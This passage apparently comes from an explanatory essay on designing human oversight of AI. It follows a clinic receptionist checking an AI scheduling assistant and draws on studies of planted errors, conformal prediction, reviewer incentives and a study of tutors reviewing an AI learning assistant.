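| Unaided practice | She schedules one afternoon a week by hand | A proposal; studies disagree about how much skill experts lose |
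| Questions at approval | Before releasing a risky group, she writes down what would make her change her mind | A proposal for agents |
| Tracking requests for evidence | The clinic checks whether she still opens letters when more is at stake | A new proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Tracking the assistant's style | The supplier checks whether summaries become smoother as she tires | A new proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |

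Planted errors can also show roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose the clinic plants ten wrong dates in a plan, and the receptionist finds eight of them along with four real mistakes. If the real mistakes were as hard to find as the planted ones, she caught about 80 percent of them, so the plan contained about 4/0.8 = 5 real mistakes and about one remains.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of her catch rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 97 percent. If she found 80 out of 100, spread over many plans, the interval would narrow to 71 to 87 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since catching a visit moved to Christmas Day wouldn't show whether she would catch a delayed wound check. The software has to remove all the planted errors before any patient gets a text.

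Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. The measurements can also become misleading. If the clinic rewarded long review times, the receptionist could leave the page open without reading it.

Another way to save attention is to limit which cases a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The software proceeds on its own if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, so the answer in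 a one-answer set can still be wrong, and nobody would check it.

### Wanting to do the job

A receptionist can have the power, knowledge and attention to correct a date and still have good reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and make sure the hiring software treats people fairly. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. The clinic creates a similar conflict if it judges the receptionist by how quickly she answers the phone and also expects her to check every urgent visit.

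People may pay more attention if they expect to explain their decisions. But if the receptionist has to write a report only when she overrides the assistant, she has a reason to approve. The clinic could avoid this by asking her to explain a small random sample of both approvals and overrides. Poor job design can also lead people to override good answers just to feel needed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from approval, and that employers drop targets that discourage scrutiny. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that workplaces often penalise the person who overrides the system. People hired to check AI may also hand the checking to AI. The column cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

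*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues tested that idea in a workplace. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant for their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved. The tutors knew the subject and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. They still found it repetitive, and after six weeks most didn't know whether their comments had any effect.

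In week nine the researchers added six features:

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors could concentrate on the interesting ones, and seven of the eight valued this control | The work was still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community | All but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less |
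| An inbox with comments on their feedback | It was a welcome check on how they were doing | The comments came too rarely |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Tutors could discuss hard cases with colleagues | Few needed it to manage their time |
| Messages to students | Tutors could correct a specific problem directly | Students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, using the tutors' comments | Tutors saw that their work could change the assistant | They saw no steady improvement afterwards |

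Seven of the eight tutors rated their own mastery of the task higher than before, and the other's rating stayed the same. But the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant only once, so tutors still couldn't tell whether most of their work mattered. The interface couldn't solve this problem, because it can show the effect of a correction only when there is one.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for judging the assistant. One tutor noticed having criticised it for opposite things in two conversations. The new features let tutors compare opinions, but somebody in charge of the course had to decide how much help a good assistant should give. Faas and colleagues point out that if nobody does, whichever tutor is reading a conversation makes that decision.

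The study gives evidence about what can go wrong in such a job, but it doesn't measure how well each feature works, because it had only eight tutors, about three weeks of the new interface and no comparison group. It also didn't count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. It is still unusual in following people who oversaw an AI system as part of their ordinary job, and the tutors' two unsolved problems could easily arise at the clinic. The receptionist needs to know that her corrections reach the scheduling rules, and the practice has to decide whether an early date matters more than seeing the same doctor.

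### The clinic assistant from request to undo

Suppose the clinic has rebuilt its assistant, and a doctor takes all of May off. The receptionist types, "Move all the doctor's May visits, but don't make anyone urgent wait." The doctor has 240 visits that month, including a wound check.

| Step | What happens | Goals it serves | What stays off the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The assistant turns her sentence into a short form with the dates, the number of visits and the staff who can cover. She corrects it | Explained, controllable | How the language model processed her sentence |
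| 2. Limits | Ordinary software enforces the practice's rules: no date past a known deadline, no cancellations, no texts before release | Interpretable, tested, controllable | Rules that no visit has broken |
| 3. Facts | The language model finds deadlines in hospital letters and links each one to the sentence it came from. The records system supplies surgery dates | Explained, tested | The rest of each letter |
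| 4. Ranking | The points table, with eight points for recent surgery, puts the visits in order. The nurse can change the points | Interpretable, controllable | The scores of routine visits |
| 5. Draft | The assistant fills in a copy of the calendar. A live display shows its progress and which staff are running out of slots. The receptionist can pause it | Explained, controllable | The 720 separate steps and the reasoning trace |
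| 6. Review | She checks the visits in three groups, some of which contain planted errors | Explained, tested, controllable | Attributions and confidence percentages |
| 7. Release | She confirms each group once, and the texts go out twenty at a time | Controllable | A prompt for every text |
| 8. Log and undo | Separate software records every change and text. She can reverse one visit or a whole group | Tested, controllable | The log, unless it disagrees with the assistant's report |

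The language model does the parts that need language, and a person can read the rules that decide who goes first. Step 3 is the weak point, because readable rules don't help if the model has overlooked a deadline. Nurses would have to test that step on several hundred of the clinic's old letters. The surgery dates provide a second check, since they don't pass through the model. If the records show recent surgery but the model has found no deadline, the software shows the receptionist the visit.

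In step 6, suppose 28 visits have a deadline or follow recent surgery, and the assistant could not place another 12 within the limits. The other 200 are routine. For ten of the 28, the receptionist picks a date before she sees the assistant's, which takes a minute per visit. For the other 18, she compares the proposed date with the deadline beside it, spending half a minute on each. She then glances at 20 randomly chosen routine visits for 15 seconds each. These checks take 24 minutes. After a break, she spends two minutes on each of the 12 unplaced visits, or another 24 minutes in total. This also gives her practice at the hardest part of the job. The whole review takes 48 minutes, compared with two hours and forty minutes for approving every step.

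The clinic saves work by leaving 180 of the 200 routine visits unchecked. Even if all 20 in the sample are fine, there could be as many as 26 bad dates among the 200. Checking a sample can't protect this month's patients, but it can reveal a decline over time. If she checks 20 routine dates a week for 15 weeks and finds nothing wrong, the 300 clean results suggest a failure rate below about 1 percent, provided the assistant and its work haven't changed. To protect patients today, the clinic has to rely on the limits and on sorting visits into the right group.

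When the receptionist corrects a date, she marks whether it was wrong only for that patient or whether the rule itself is wrong. The nurse reviews the problems with the rule each month, changes the points table if necessary, and tells the receptionist what changed. The tutors had wanted this kind of response to their comments. The practice manager decides which priorities apply, so that two receptionists don't apply opposite standards.

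Sending the texts in groups of twenty limits the damage from a mistake found late. If the receptionist spots one after the second group, she can press pause before the other 200 patients are texted. Undo restores the draft calendar and lists the 40 patients who have already had a text, because someone has to contact those whose dates will change again. The doctor is still away in May, so a visit that the receptionist takes out of the plan goes to a waiting list instead of its old slot.

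The clinic's records might contain neither a letter nor a surgery date for a patient who had surgery at a private hospital. The wound check would then count as routine under the limits and the points table, and the receptionist would treat it as routine too. The clinic therefore uses each text to ask patients to call if they have had recent surgery or a hospital has given them a deadline, and it keeps a few early slots free for those who call.
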